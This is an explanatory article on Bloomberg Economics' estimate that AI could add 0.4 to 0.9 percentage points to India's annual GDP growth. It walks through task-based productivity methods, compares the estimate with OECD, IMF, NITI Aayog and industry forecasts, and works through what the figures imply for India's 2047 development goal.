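# Bloomberg Economics' estimate of how much AI could add to India's GDP growth

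## What did Bloomberg Economics estimate?

In October 2026, Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial data and news company Bloomberg, estimated that artificial intelligence (AI) could raise India's annual GDP growth by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. The gain would come from higher productivity, as AI that can write computer code, draft documents or answer customers lets Indian workers and firms produce more. The size of the gain depends on how businesses adopt AI and whether workers move into higher-value roles as their tasks change.

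India was already growing fast. Bloomberg Economics expected growth of 6.9% in 2026, and the World Bank expected 7.1% for the fiscal year that ends in March 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *World Bank Raises India GDP Growth Forecast To 7.1% For FY27*. If growth were otherwise around 7%, the upper end of the AI range would raise that rate by about an eighth. Faster growth would help Prime Minister Narendra Modi pursue his goal of making India a developed country by 2047, known as Viksit Bharat.

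### The report and the forum

The AI figure comes from a wider report on India's economy that Bloomberg Economics released on 12 October 2026. Press accounts credit the report to the organisation as a whole, and the only one of its economists they quote by name is Tom Orlik, the chief economist.

The date was probably chosen to fit the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, the company's flagship conference, which opened in New Delhi the next morning and ran until 15 October. Bloomberg New Economy (2026) had announced it in May as the eighth forum and the first in India, with more than 500 leaders from government and business. Bloomberg New Economy's *2026 Program* (2026) lists a ten-minute slot for Orlik on the first morning, just before a panel on India's place in a world of great-power rivalry. Orlik also spoke to a reporter at the forum, and Business Standard published the interview, *AI gains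 may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026), on 15 October. It is the fullest public explanation of the AI figure from anyone at Bloomberg Economics.

Bloomberg had business reasons to be in Delhi. India is the second-largest market for its website, and Axios' *Bloomberg Media makes major move into India* (2026) described the forum as part of a broader commercial push into the region. These interests are relevant to a report on India's prospects, but the report is not simply promotional. Bloomberg Economics also warned in it about weak infrastructure and the threat automation poses to India's IT services firms.

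### Where the two numbers come from

Most of the coverage gave only the upper figure. IANS's news agency summary, *India emerging as ‘major pole’ amid capital shifts, AI evolution* (2026), puts AI's boost to growth at "up to 0.9 per cent annually". Orlik also mentioned only the upper figure in the interview. The lower figure, 0.4, comes from Kumar's *India's Free Trade Agreements Could Boost GDP By $170 Billion By 2035*, updated on 13 October in the Free Press Journal, a Mumbai newspaper. The article is mostly about trade, but in its last sentence Kumar gives the full range and says the gain would come through productivity improvements. Kumar gives no assumptions for either figure.

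The press accounts give the range and Orlik's description of the circumstances in which India might reach the top of it, but they leave out nearly everything else a reader would need to check the numbers. They do not give the growth path Bloomberg Economics assumed without AI, or how many years the extra growth would last. They also omit the share of Indian work that AI could speed up, the size of the time savings, and the pace of adoption behind the 0.4 and the 0.9.

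### What the terms mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. GDP growth is the yearly rise in that value after inflation. For example, if the value of a country's output rises from 100 trillion rupees one year to 111 trillion the next, while prices rise by 4%, its GDP has grown by a little under 7%.

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If growth goes from 7% to 7.9%, it has risen by 0.9 percentage points. A rise of 0.9 *per cent* would be far smaller, taking growth from 7% to about 7.06%. IANS wrote "per cent", and the Hindi daily Jagran, which drew on the IANS report, printed "0.9%" in *Free Trade Agreements और AI भारत के नए ग्रोथ इंजन*. Both almost certainly meant percentage points, the unit that Kumar and Business Standard used.

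Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. A clerk who uses AI to process twelve invoices an hour instead of ten is 20% more productive, provided there are twelve invoices to process. Rediff's *Is AI Really Boosting India's Economy?* (2026) describes large Indian IT services firms that reported cutting coding and testing time by 20 to 30% in selected workflows, yet their revenue growth stayed subdued. The time saved went into fixed-price contracts, profit margins and quality control, so very little of the gain would have shown up in national statistics.

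Productivity can also grow without GDP growing by the same amount. GDP equals the hours people work multiplied by what they produce per hour, so GDP growth is roughly the growth in hours plus the growth in output per hour. If AI raises output per hour but reduces the hours people work, the lost hours cancel some or all of the gain.

It therefore matters whether AI leads to augmentation, where it makes people more productive in jobs they keep, or displacement, where it does their work and they must find something else. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents who handle 1,000 calls an hour, and AI lets each agent handle 25% more. With augmentation, all 100 agents stay and the centre handles 1,250 calls. With displacement, the owner keeps 80 agents, who handle the same 1,000 calls, and the other 20 lose their jobs. Output per agent rises to 12.5 calls an hour in both cases, but with displacement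 the economy produces nothing extra until the 20 find new work. If that work is worth more than answering calls, the economy gains substantially. If they end up in casual labour or without a job, it gains little or nothing.

### The conditions on the estimate

In the Business Standard interview, Orlik said that AI could add the 0.9 if it mainly augments workers, letting them keep their jobs and get more done. He gave no growth figure for the alternative, in which AI replaces workers. He said that nobody yet knows which will happen, and that choices by businesses and policymakers would help decide it.

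The first condition, on how businesses adopt AI, matters because a firm can use an AI system to serve more customers with the same staff or the same number with fewer staff. The call centre example shows how differently those two choices affect GDP. Orlik also thought that firms would take years to build AI into the way they operate, and expected the productivity gains to be three to five years away.

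The condition that workers move into higher-value roles is slightly broader than what Orlik said in the interview, where he spoke of people becoming more productive in the jobs they have. A programmer who spends less time typing code and more time designing systems has moved into a higher-value role without changing employer, but the 20 call-centre agents need new jobs elsewhere. In both cases, the time AI frees adds to GDP only once someone fills it with work that customers will pay for.

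On the day the forum opened, Hindustan Times' *Emerging economies need to use AI differently* (2026) argued that emerging economies should aim for as much augmentation as they can, and should not adopt AI with automation as the goal. Its examples are a farmer, a construction worker and a nurse, whose decisions AI could improve without replacing their work. These examples suit India, where such jobs are far more common than jobs in software. Orlik, by contrast, expected AI to have a limited immediate effect on work such as farming and a larger effect on professional services.

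The public material does not establish what the 0.4 figure represents. Since 0.9 corresponds to one path for workers, 0.4 could correspond to the other, in which AI takes jobs, but neither Orlik nor Kumar made that connection. The lower figure could also reflect Indian firms adopting AI slowly, or AI saving less time on each task than its makers hope, or it could be the bottom of a statistical range around one central case. If 0.4 is the slow-adoption case and everyone still keeps their job, a future of heavy job losses might lie outside the range, and the range would be narrower than the real uncertainty.

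### Why the AI figure is separate from the growth forecast

Bloomberg Economics forecast that India's economy would grow 6.9% in calendar year 2026 and 7.4% in 2027, according to Business Standard's *FTAs can add $170 billion to India's GDP by 2035* (2026). The AI range, by contrast, is a conditional scenario for how much faster India could grow if certain things came true, compared with a baseline in which they didn't.

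No published account includes the AI gain in the 6.9%, and Orlik's answers to Business Standard suggest that it is not included. When asked what the forecast rested on, he talked about oil. The base case assumed a price of around $99 a barrel in the fourth quarter of 2026, $90 in the following quarter, and an average of $80 in fiscal year 2027-28. The risks he listed were the Iran war, American data centres drawing in the world's capital, and El Niño, the Pacific weather pattern, which threatens farm output. He said growth could beat the forecast if those shocks eased, for example with oil at $70. He discussed AI as a source of faster growth only when the interviewer raised it separately. Productivity gains are also three to five years away, so not much could show up in 2026.

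The growth forecast rises by 0.5 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, which happens to fall within the AI range, but cheaper oil is a much more likely reason than AI, given the assumptions Orlik described. It is also unsafe to add 0.9 to 6.9 and conclude that AI will raise India's growth to 7.8%, because the 6.9% is for a single year with an oil shock, while the AI gain would come later, on top of a baseline that Bloomberg Economics has not publicly specified.

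In the same report's trade figures, Bloomberg Economics valued a 2.1% gain in GDP in 2035 at about $170 billion in 2025 dollars, which implies a baseline economy of roughly $8 trillion that year. It is unknown whether the AI estimate uses the same baseline.

### The AI figure among the report's other subjects

Trade got most of the attention. Bloomberg Economics calculated that the free trade agreements already in force would leave India's GDP 1.2% above the baseline in 2035. Agreements with the European Union and New Zealand, if they take effect from 2027, would raise that to 1.7%. A deal with the United States would add 0.2 percentage points, and deals with Israel and with the Gulf and Eurasian trade blocs would add another 0.2, bringing the total to 2.1%. Business Standard reported that higher American tariffs would cut India's goods exports to the US by about a fifth by 2035 but have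 a negligible effect on GDP, because less than 2% of India's output depends on US markets.

The 2.1% trade estimate is a one-time increase in the level of GDP, which would leave the economy that much larger by 2035 than it otherwise would have been. The AI range is an addition to growth in each year. Spread evenly over the nine years to 2035, the trade gain is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, so even the low end of the AI range is larger for as long as it lasts. The trade estimate is much better specified, though, with an end date, a stated baseline and a breakdown by trade agreement. No equivalent details are public for the AI estimate.

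Bloomberg Economics counted 820 million Indians living in urban surroundings and argued that better municipal government, infrastructure and land-use planning could use that density to raise productivity. AI could also raise productivity, and the two gains could overlap because the professional services that AI is most likely to change tend to cluster in cities.

According to IANS, the report's section on capital flows estimates that investment flows between rival countries are 40% lower than those between allies, and finds that capital is concentrating on AI and semiconductors. Much of that money is going to the United States. India therefore has to compete for funds with the AI industry, whose products are supposed to raise India's growth. Kumar describes the gain of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points as coming "despite" this concentration of capital, so it is unclear whether Bloomberg Economics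 subtracted the effect of scarcer investment before arriving at the range or treated it separately.

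## How do economists turn AI's effect on tasks into a growth figure?

Orlik told Business Standard that Bloomberg Economics assesses AI's impact by looking at tasks rather than just occupations. Economists have estimated AI's effect on growth this way since at least 2024. The basic calculation multiplies three estimates: how much of an economy's work AI could speed up, how much of that work firms will actually do with AI, and how much the firms will save. No public source confirms that Bloomberg Economics used this method, but Orlik's remark makes it the most likely starting point for the 0.4 and 0.9 figures.

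### From a list of tasks to a growth rate

Economists start from a list of tasks rather than job titles because AI rarely affects a whole job evenly. An accountant reconciles ledgers, drafts letters to the tax office and persuades clients to hand over missing receipts, and AI helps much less with the last of these. Most economists use O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks workers do in each occupation.

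Economists then need to judge whether AI could help with each task, and many use the ratings that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published in 2024. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, uses those ratings. It counts a task as exposed if a 2023 language model could help someone do it at least 50% faster. By this measure, AI could speed up 20% of the tasks in India's economy, the lowest share among OECD and G20 countries, compared with 40% in Luxembourg. If software built on the same models is included, the shares across countries range from just over 30% to 60%.

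Firms won't necessarily use AI for every task it can speed up. Software that reads invoices may pay for itself at a company with a million invoices a year but lose money at a shop with two hundred. Saving an hour of work is also worth less where wages are lower, so some uses of AI that are profitable in New York should be unprofitable in Nagpur. Economists therefore estimate what share of the exposed tasks firms will do with AI within a set period, usually ten years.

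Economists take the saving on each task from studies that compare workers with and without AI. They weight each task by its share of wages or output, so a saving in banking counts for more than the same saving in a tiny industry. They then spread the total over the years.

The justification for simply multiplying is a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, when one activity becomes more efficient, the whole economy's productivity rises by the size of the improvement times that activity's share of the economy. For AI this gives:

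gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of GDP from tasks done with AI × average cost saving on those tasks

With many tasks, the formula is ΔTFP ≈ Σ sᵢ × cᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of GDP that comes from task i and cᵢ is the proportional fall in its cost. ΔTFP is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

If tasks worth 10% of GDP become 20% cheaper, the economy can do the same work with 2% fewer resources and use what it saves to produce something else, so TFP rises by about 2%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The theorem is strictly true only for small improvements in an economy where prices track costs, and the gain depends on finding other uses for the freed workers and machines.

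The eventual gain in output also tends to be larger than the gain in TFP. Higher productivity makes new offices, machines and software more profitable, so firms invest more. Filippucci and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the TFP gain by 1.5, a shortcut they call simplistic. The same forecast can therefore be expressed as two quite different numbers. An earlier OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), put AI's contribution at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. The labour productivity range is identical to Bloomberg's range for India, but it is an estimate for the United States, and the match is probably a coincidence.

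### Acemoglu's calculation for the United States

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known use of the formula in 2024, later published in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). Its forecast is now mostly of historical interest because its evidence comes from AI systems of 2023 and earlier, but later estimates largely follow its structure.

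Acemoglu counted work as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities, and found that such work earned about 20% of American wages. A study of computer vision, which lets machines interpret images, had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks the technology could do. Acemoglu applied that share to AI in general and so estimated that it would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years (20% × 23%).

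Acemoglu assumed that AI would reduce labour costs by 27%, the midpoint between a 14% gain in customer support and a 40% gain in writing. Labour makes up a little over half the total cost of the tasks, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, which is how much higher American TFP would be after ten years than without AI. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which would be barely noticeable in an economy growing at 7%.

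The 23% is the least secure number because it describes cameras and image recognition rather than software that writes and reasons. Doubling it doubles the answer. Acemoglu had a reason to expect an even lower answer. As *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) notes in its review of this literature, he expected firms to automate the easy-to-learn tasks first, which would leave AI with harder ones and smaller gains as it spread.

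### How other economists got larger numbers

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework in 2024 with a different value for every input, and got an answer ten times as large. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) list Aghion and Bunel's inputs in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper: AI could affect 60% of tasks in developed countries, firms would find it profitable for half of those, and it would save 40% of the labour cost. Multiplying these gives 12%. If labour is 57% of costs, the gain is 6.8% over ten years, which is Aghion and Bunel's median estimate. Their full range is 0.7% to 12.4%, and Acemoglu's result is just below it.

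The OECD economists replaced the single guess about profitability with a forecast of how AI will spread among firms. They looked at how widely Americans used earlier technologies ten years after a user-friendly version appeared. Electricity had reached 23% of firms, computers and the internet about 40%, and mobile phones 60% of individuals. They then assumed that AI would follow one of those three paths, and counted only firms that use it in their core business, because occasional use, such as drafting an email, doesn't change a company's productivity much. They set the saving on each task at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results.

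With these inputs, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, where finance and other knowledge-intensive services are large. In Italy and Japan it would add 0.2 to 0.8 points. A companion review, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), put the American TFP gain at around 0.3 to 0.7 points a year, roughly five to ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

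*AI Meets Trade* extended the calculation to India, where the result depends heavily on how many firms use AI, which is uncertain. There were no comparable official surveys of Indian firms, so Filippucci and colleagues first predicted AI use from India's digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation. Their model put the share of Indian firms using AI intensively in their core business at 0.04%. But several ad hoc international surveys suggested that adoption was about 50% higher in India than in the United States, or roughly 9.3%. The economists kept both figures but mostly discussed the higher one. Using that figure, they estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1 percentage points to annual growth in India's real income per head over ten years, depending on how fast AI spreads and how much of it firms can put to use.

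The two starting points differ by a factor of more than 200, and a rough calculation illustrates the effect on the growth estimate. If AI brings a 30% saving on 30% of tasks, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points in ten years, TFP rises by 3.6%. With the multiplier of 1.5, output rises by 5.4%, or about half a point a year. If the share of firms rises by only 5 points, roughly what the economists project for Mexico, the gain is less than a tenth of a point a year. India's gain could therefore be respectable or negligible depending on how quickly its firms adopt AI, even with the same technology and mix of jobs.

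The IMF economists took a different route to country figures. They started with an assumed gain for the United States and scaled it for everywhere else:

TFP gain in a country = US gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure here is the share of workers in occupations that AI can strongly affect. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. A country with 60% of America's exposure and 70% of its preparedness would get 42% of the American gain. The economists normally set access at 1. They cut it to 0.5, which halves the gain, in a scenario where export controls keep advanced chips and other AI technology out of emerging economies other than China.

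Cerutti and colleagues took two US benchmarks, TFP gains of 1.5% and 4.3% over ten years, and fed the scaled figures into the IMF's model of the world economy. In the model, world GDP was 1.3% to nearly 4% higher after a decade. For the group made up of Russia, Central Asia and emerging Asia outside China, the gain was 1.0% to 3.0%, or about 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year. The IMF's *Business Growth and Innovation Can Boost India’s Productivity* (2026) gives a similar order of magnitude, estimating that TFP in emerging Asia, including India, could rise by roughly 0.3 to 3 percentage points over a decade.

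These figures are much lower than the OECD economists' figure for India, mainly because the IMF economists lower their estimates for weak preparedness, while the OECD economists' preferred case has Indian firms already ahead of American ones. The IMF approach matches the usual expectation for poorer countries. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues argue in *AI and the global productivity divide* that low- and lower-middle-income countries risk benefiting less because they have fewer knowledge-intensive services and more barriers to adoption. India's services sector is unusually large for a lower-middle-income country, so this argument may fit India less well than most.

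### How much does AI speed workers up?

All these estimates need a figure for the saving per task, which economists have taken from a fairly small set of studies. The gains in these studies generally fall between 10% and 65%, according to *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026).

The customer-support figure comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, published in 2025. They followed more than 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, while a software company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved around 14% more problems per hour. This is perhaps the most relevant study for India, since the work and wages resemble those in an Indian call centre.

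Cui and colleagues (2025) ran three field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at large companies, giving a random subset access to an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks. Inexperienced developers tend to gain the most. Across the coding studies that Gambacorta and colleagues reviewed, output rose by 21% to 67% for juniors and by 7% to 26% for seniors.

Some newer results show larger productivity gains than the 30% in the OECD formula or Acemoglu's 27%. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave law students realistic legal assignments, with and without AI tools, and Filippucci and colleagues report that productivity rose by 34% to 140%.

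*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much faster people work as AI models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, each with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. If that continued for ten years, a task would take 43% as long as at the start. The study then applied Acemoglu's formula to this projection, multiplying 19.9% of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and labour's 57% share of costs. This gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

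That calculation probably overstates the gain by a lot. The 175.1% is a rise in output per hour, but the formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs about 64% less time for each task, and using 64% in the formula gives a ten-year gain of about 7%. The study also left out the share of tasks for which AI is profitable. Including Acemoglu's 23% lowers the gain to about 1.7%. Better AI should be profitable for more than 23% of tasks, so on these inputs the gain is presumably between 1.7% and 7%. Even 1.7% is two and a half times Acemoglu's estimate, so the finding that newer models save more time still holds after the correction.

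Savings in experiments may not carry over to ordinary work. Researchers tend to choose tasks that AI is good at and that have a clear beginning and end, while an employee's day also includes a lot of waiting, checking and meetings. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of Danish workers to administrative records and found that people who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their working time on average. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites the same research as finding small effects on earnings and hours. The 3% average is compatible with a 30% saving on the tasks people used AI for, if those tasks made up only a tenth of their work. The Danish data also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are a better guide to how slowly workplaces change than to what the technology can now do.

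### An illustration for India

Running the formula backwards shows how much productivity would have to rise to produce Bloomberg's range. The calculation below is an illustration, not Bloomberg Economics' model.

Finance, information technology and professional services make up about 23% of India's gross value added, according to a report by Equirus Economics that IANS's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026) describes. Gross value added is what a sector produces minus the inputs it buys from others, and the sectors' totals add up to GDP before taxes and subsidies on products. Suppose that all of AI's gains came from this 23% of the economy. Then:

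- for 0.4 points of extra GDP growth, productivity growth in these sectors would have to rise by 0.4 ÷ 0.23 = 1.7 points a year;
- for 0.9 points, it would have to rise by 0.9 ÷ 0.23 = 3.9 points a year.

Over ten years the lower figure compounds to a productivity gain of about 19%, and the upper one to about 47%.

The OECD inputs give some idea of whether that is feasible. In knowledge-intensive services, AI could speed up between 50% and 80% of tasks. If every firm in these sectors used AI for all of those tasks and saved 30% on each, TFP would rise by 15% to 24%, and output per worker by about 22% to 36% after the extra investment. The 0.4 is therefore feasible over a decade, but only with very wide adoption. The 0.9 is not feasible on these inputs even if every firm adopts AI, because it would require a saving closer to 40% per task. Newer experiments make a saving of that size more plausible.

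Two other assumptions would make 0.9 easier to reach. The boost might last only five years, in which case the sectors would need a gain of about 21%. Or some of it might come from the other 77% of the economy. If AI raised productivity growth there by just 0.3 points a year, the three service sectors would need an extra 2.9 points instead of 3.9. A small improvement in farming, shops and factories adds a lot because they make up so much of the economy.

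### What the method leaves out

The formula covers tasks that people already do, but AI may also lead to new products and industries. It could also speed up research, and productivity might then keep growing faster instead of settling at a higher level. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the biggest flaw in Acemoglu's paper, and suggests that heavier use of computing power in research could by itself double the rate of productivity growth. Other economists expect human bottlenecks to limit the gain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which AI automates both production and research but the remaining slow steps hold back the rest, and one in which growth accelerates without limit despite them.

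The treatment of investment is also crude. A multiplier of 1.5 allows for the offices and machines that firms add once they are more productive, but Filippucci and colleagues don't count the cost of producing AI itself, including training and running the models. The IMF model handles investment better because its firms decide how much to invest and must borrow to do it. Inflation also rises modestly at first in that model, because people start spending their expected income before the extra output arrives.

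Demand determines where the saved time goes. If accounting becomes a third cheaper and clients buy only slightly more of it, some accountants will have to work elsewhere. Gambacorta and colleagues point out that these workers may move into activities where productivity is low and AI is of little help, which would cancel part of the gain. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Multiplying today's sector shares by an expected saving leaves this effect out.

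Trade can change the result in either direction. When AI makes foreign software and financial services cheaper, Indian buyers benefit, but Indian exporters have to match the lower prices. The most exposed services supply nearly 30% of India's exports, one of the highest shares among the countries in *AI Meets Trade*. Filippucci and colleagues tested the case of a country that didn't adopt AI while everyone else did. The typical OECD country gained only about 0.03 points a year, because lost export competitiveness offset almost all the benefit of cheaper imports. In a model by Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), economists at the World Trade Organization, AI also lowers the cost of trading, which helps to raise both trade and growth.

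Ordinary growth forecasts usually assume some continued technological progress. Filippucci and colleagues therefore warn against simply adding their estimated AI gains to such a forecast, which may already include part of them.

The most important omission for India is probably employment. Filippucci and colleagues hold the share of people in work constant, and they don't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, because a firm needs fewer hours for the same output either way. The IMF model doesn't explicitly include unemployment. Yet Orlik tied the 0.9 figure to people keeping their jobs. Such a task-based calculation would give the same result for both of his paths, so Bloomberg Economics must either have added a separate step for what happens to displaced workers or have assumed from the start that they all stay employed.

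## How large is the gain, and how does it compare with other forecasts for India?

Suppose India's economy would grow by 6.5% a year without AI, slightly below its current pace. In ten years it would be 88% larger than today. With an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth each year it would be 95% larger, and with an extra 0.9 points it would have slightly more than doubled. Dividing one path by the other gives AI's contribution:

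- at 0.4 points, (1.069 ÷ 1.065)^10 ≈ 1.038, so the economy ends up 3.8% larger than it would have been without AI;
- at 0.9 points, (1.074 ÷ 1.065)^10 ≈ 1.088, so it ends up 8.8% larger.

By 2047, after 21 years, the gains are 8.2% and 19.3%. The 6.5% baseline is an illustration, since Bloomberg Economics hasn't published its own, but the choice has little effect on these percentages. A 5.7% baseline would give almost exactly the same ten-year gains.

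India's GDP was about $3.9 trillion in 2025, according to *The India AI Edge 2026* (2026), a report the consultancy Zinnov wrote with OpenAI and the investment firm Z47. Ten years of 6.5% growth would take that to about $7.3 trillion in 2025 prices, and AI would add between $280 billion and $640 billion to GDP in the tenth year alone. That would put India about seven months ahead of the 6.5% growth path at the low end of Bloomberg's range and sixteen months ahead at the high end.

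### How long would the extra growth last?

Bloomberg's range has no published start or end date, and those dates matter much more than the baseline. Against the same 6.5% path, four possibilities look like this:

| Years in which AI raises growth | Gain in GDP by 2036 | Gain in GDP by 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2047 | 3.8% to 8.8% | 8.2% to 19.3% |
| 2031 to 2047 | 1.9% to 4.3% | 6.2% to 14.4% |
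| 2026 to 2036 only | 3.8% to 8.8% | 3.8% to 8.8% |
| 2031 to 2041 only | 1.9% to 4.3% | 3.8% to 8.8% |

Orlik expected the productivity gains to be three to five years away, so the rows that start in 2031 are closer to his description. A five-year delay roughly halves what India gains by 2036.

The first row shows a growth effect, and the third shows a level effect. With a growth effect, the economy grows faster every year for as long as the effect continues, so it keeps pulling further ahead of its old path. With a level effect, the economy moves up to a higher path and then grows at its old rate, so it stays, say, 8.8% larger than it would have been.

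The task-based method produces a level effect because it covers a fixed list of tasks. Once firms use AI for every task on the list where it is profitable, that source of growth runs out. For growth to stay 0.9 percentage points higher until 2047, AI would have to keep taking on new tasks or speed up research. That could well happen, but the 19.3% figure depends on this additional assumption.

Headlines often blur the difference between a higher level of GDP and faster annual growth. Outlook Business' *AI Could Boost India's GDP by 1.3%* describes an estimate by Acuité Ratings & Research, an Indian rating agency, that AI could add 1.3% to GDP by 2035. The more natural reading is that GDP would be 1.3% higher by then, which comes to about 0.13 points of extra growth a year, well below Bloomberg's low figure. If the estimate means 1.3 points of extra growth every year, the economy would be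 about 13% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be.

### The growth needed for Viksit Bharat

The usual figure for the growth India needs is 8% a year. *AI for Viksit Bharat*, published in September 2025 by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, uses this figure. PwC India's *AI Edge for Viksit Bharat* gives the goal as long-term growth of more than 8%, while Zinnov and its partners put it at 7.8%. The 7.8% figure is lower only because it has a different starting point. Growth of 8% from NITI Aayog's $3.6 trillion in 2024 and growth of 7.8% from $3.9 trillion in 2025 both produce an economy of about $8.3 trillion in 2035.

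From a 6.5% baseline, Bloomberg's estimates imply that AI would raise growth to between 6.9% and 7.4%, closing roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the gap to 8%. Over the 21 years to 2047, growth of 8% would leave the economy 34% larger than growth of 6.5%, while the AI gain alone would leave it at most 19% larger. On these numbers, AI helps a lot at the upper end, but India would still need a substantial improvement from other sources to reach 8%.

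That conclusion is quite sensitive to how fast India would grow anyway. NITI Aayog assumes 5.7%, which it calls the current growth rate, although Bloomberg Economics and the World Bank both put growth in 2026 at around 7%. Adding 0.9 points to 5.7% brings growth only to 6.6%. But if baseline growth were 0.8 points higher, at 6.5%, the economy would reach $7.2 trillion in 2035 from NITI Aayog's own starting point. That is as much as NITI Aayog projects from 5.7% growth plus its highest estimate of the gain from AI adoption.

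Bloomberg's own baseline may be higher still. The trade estimates in the same October report imply an economy of about $8 trillion in 2035 before any new trade deals. Reaching that from $3.9 trillion would require growth of roughly 7.5% a year, unless Bloomberg Economics also assumed that the rupee would strengthen. If the AI range uses the same baseline, even an extra 0.4 points would bring India's growth close to 8%.

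### Forecasts built around the target

In NITI Aayog's report, India's GDP reaches $6.6 trillion in 2035 if it grows at 5.7% a year, $1.7 trillion less than if it grows at 8%. The report estimates that wider use of AI across industries might fill 30 to 35% of that gap, or $500 billion to $600 billion. AI in research and development might fill another 20 to 30%, and new kinds of technology services 15 to 20%.

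The adoption figure can be converted into annual growth, because NITI Aayog gives a start, an end and a baseline:

- without the extra AI adoption, GDP goes from $3.6 trillion in 2024 to $6.6 trillion in 2035, growing by about 5.7% a year;
- with it, GDP reaches $7.1 trillion to $7.2 trillion, growing by 6.4% to 6.5% a year;
- the difference is 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

This falls near the top of Bloomberg's range. The research gains are worth $280 billion to $475 billion, according to Outlook Business' *NITI Aayog's 'AI for Viksit Bharat' Report Says AI could add $1Trn*. Adding them brings the total to between $780 billion and $1.07 trillion, or about 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

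NITI Aayog worked with the consultancy McKinsey, whose model covers about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities in 16 sectors. The analysts estimated how much of each sector's work AI could take over by 2035, given what the technology can do and whether it would be cheaper than Indian labour. They assumed that workers replaced by AI would find new work in the same sector and produce as much as before or up to 20% less.

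Suppose AI takes over a tenth of the work in an industry with 100 employees. The industry still makes everything it made before, and the ten people whose work AI now does produce another 8 to 10%. This requires customers for the extra output, and the industry has to keep all ten people employed in other work. NITI Aayog accepts elsewhere in the report that productivity gains won't turn into growth unless India finds new demand at home and abroad, but the model assumes that demand will exist.

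The model's definition of AI also includes data analytics and robots, whereas most of the task-based studies cover only language models and the software around them. NITI Aayog details the adoption gains for just two sectors, manufacturing ($85 billion to $100 billion) and financial services ($50 billion to $55 billion). Together these make up about a quarter of the total. The rest comes from sectors where the report gives much less detail about what firms would do.

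Some coverage presented the target as a forecast. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI May Add $1.7 Trillion to India's Economy by 2035* attributes that sum to AI, citing a year-end government note. In NITI Aayog's report, $1.7 trillion is the gap between the two growth paths. Even if all three uses of AI work out as hoped, they would close only 65 to 85% of that gap.

The OpenAI, Z47 and Zinnov report of May 2026 has the same structure but is more optimistic. It puts India's current growth trajectory at 6.4% a year, which would leave the economy $1 trillion short of the $8.3 trillion target in 2035. Closing that gap would take another 1.4 points of growth a year, and AI, "deployed systematically across sectors", could add 1.0 to 1.5 points. After ten years, that would make the economy roughly 10 to 15% larger, compared with 3.8 to 8.8% for Bloomberg's range.

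The close match between the estimated gain and the required gain is a little suspicious. It could be a coincidence, since NITI Aayog's first two uses of AI come to nearly the same number of points. But Zinnov doesn't show how it calculated the range in its summary, and it calls the $1 trillion a step-up that AI "must close". That describes what India needs from AI, which would be the same even if AI could deliver only half as much. The same study found that just 35% of ChatGPT messages from India relate to work, so heavy use of ChatGPT is weak evidence that output will rise.

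Estimates of this size also predate current AI systems. A study by the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad and Boston Consulting Group, reported in July 2023, found that successful adoption could add up to 1.4 percentage points a year to real GDP growth (Counterview, 2023). AI systems have improved greatly since then, but the top estimate has barely changed. Perhaps these estimates depend more on assumptions about how widely firms will adopt AI than on the systems themselves.

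### Estimates of something other than GDP

PwC India estimates that AI could unlock more than $550 billion by 2035 in agriculture, education, energy, healthcare and manufacturing. This estimate does not confirm NITI Aayog's similar figure of $500 billion to $600 billion, because the two measure different things.

PwC India calls its figure "economic value", which can be much larger than a contribution to GDP. A factory that buys $80 of parts and turns them into machines it sells for $100 contributes only $20 to GDP, because the parts already count as the supplier's output. If AI helps the factory sell 10% more machines, its sales rise by $10 but its own contribution to GDP rises by $2. Economic value might also include benefits that GDP misses almost entirely, such as better health or a shorter wait at a clinic.

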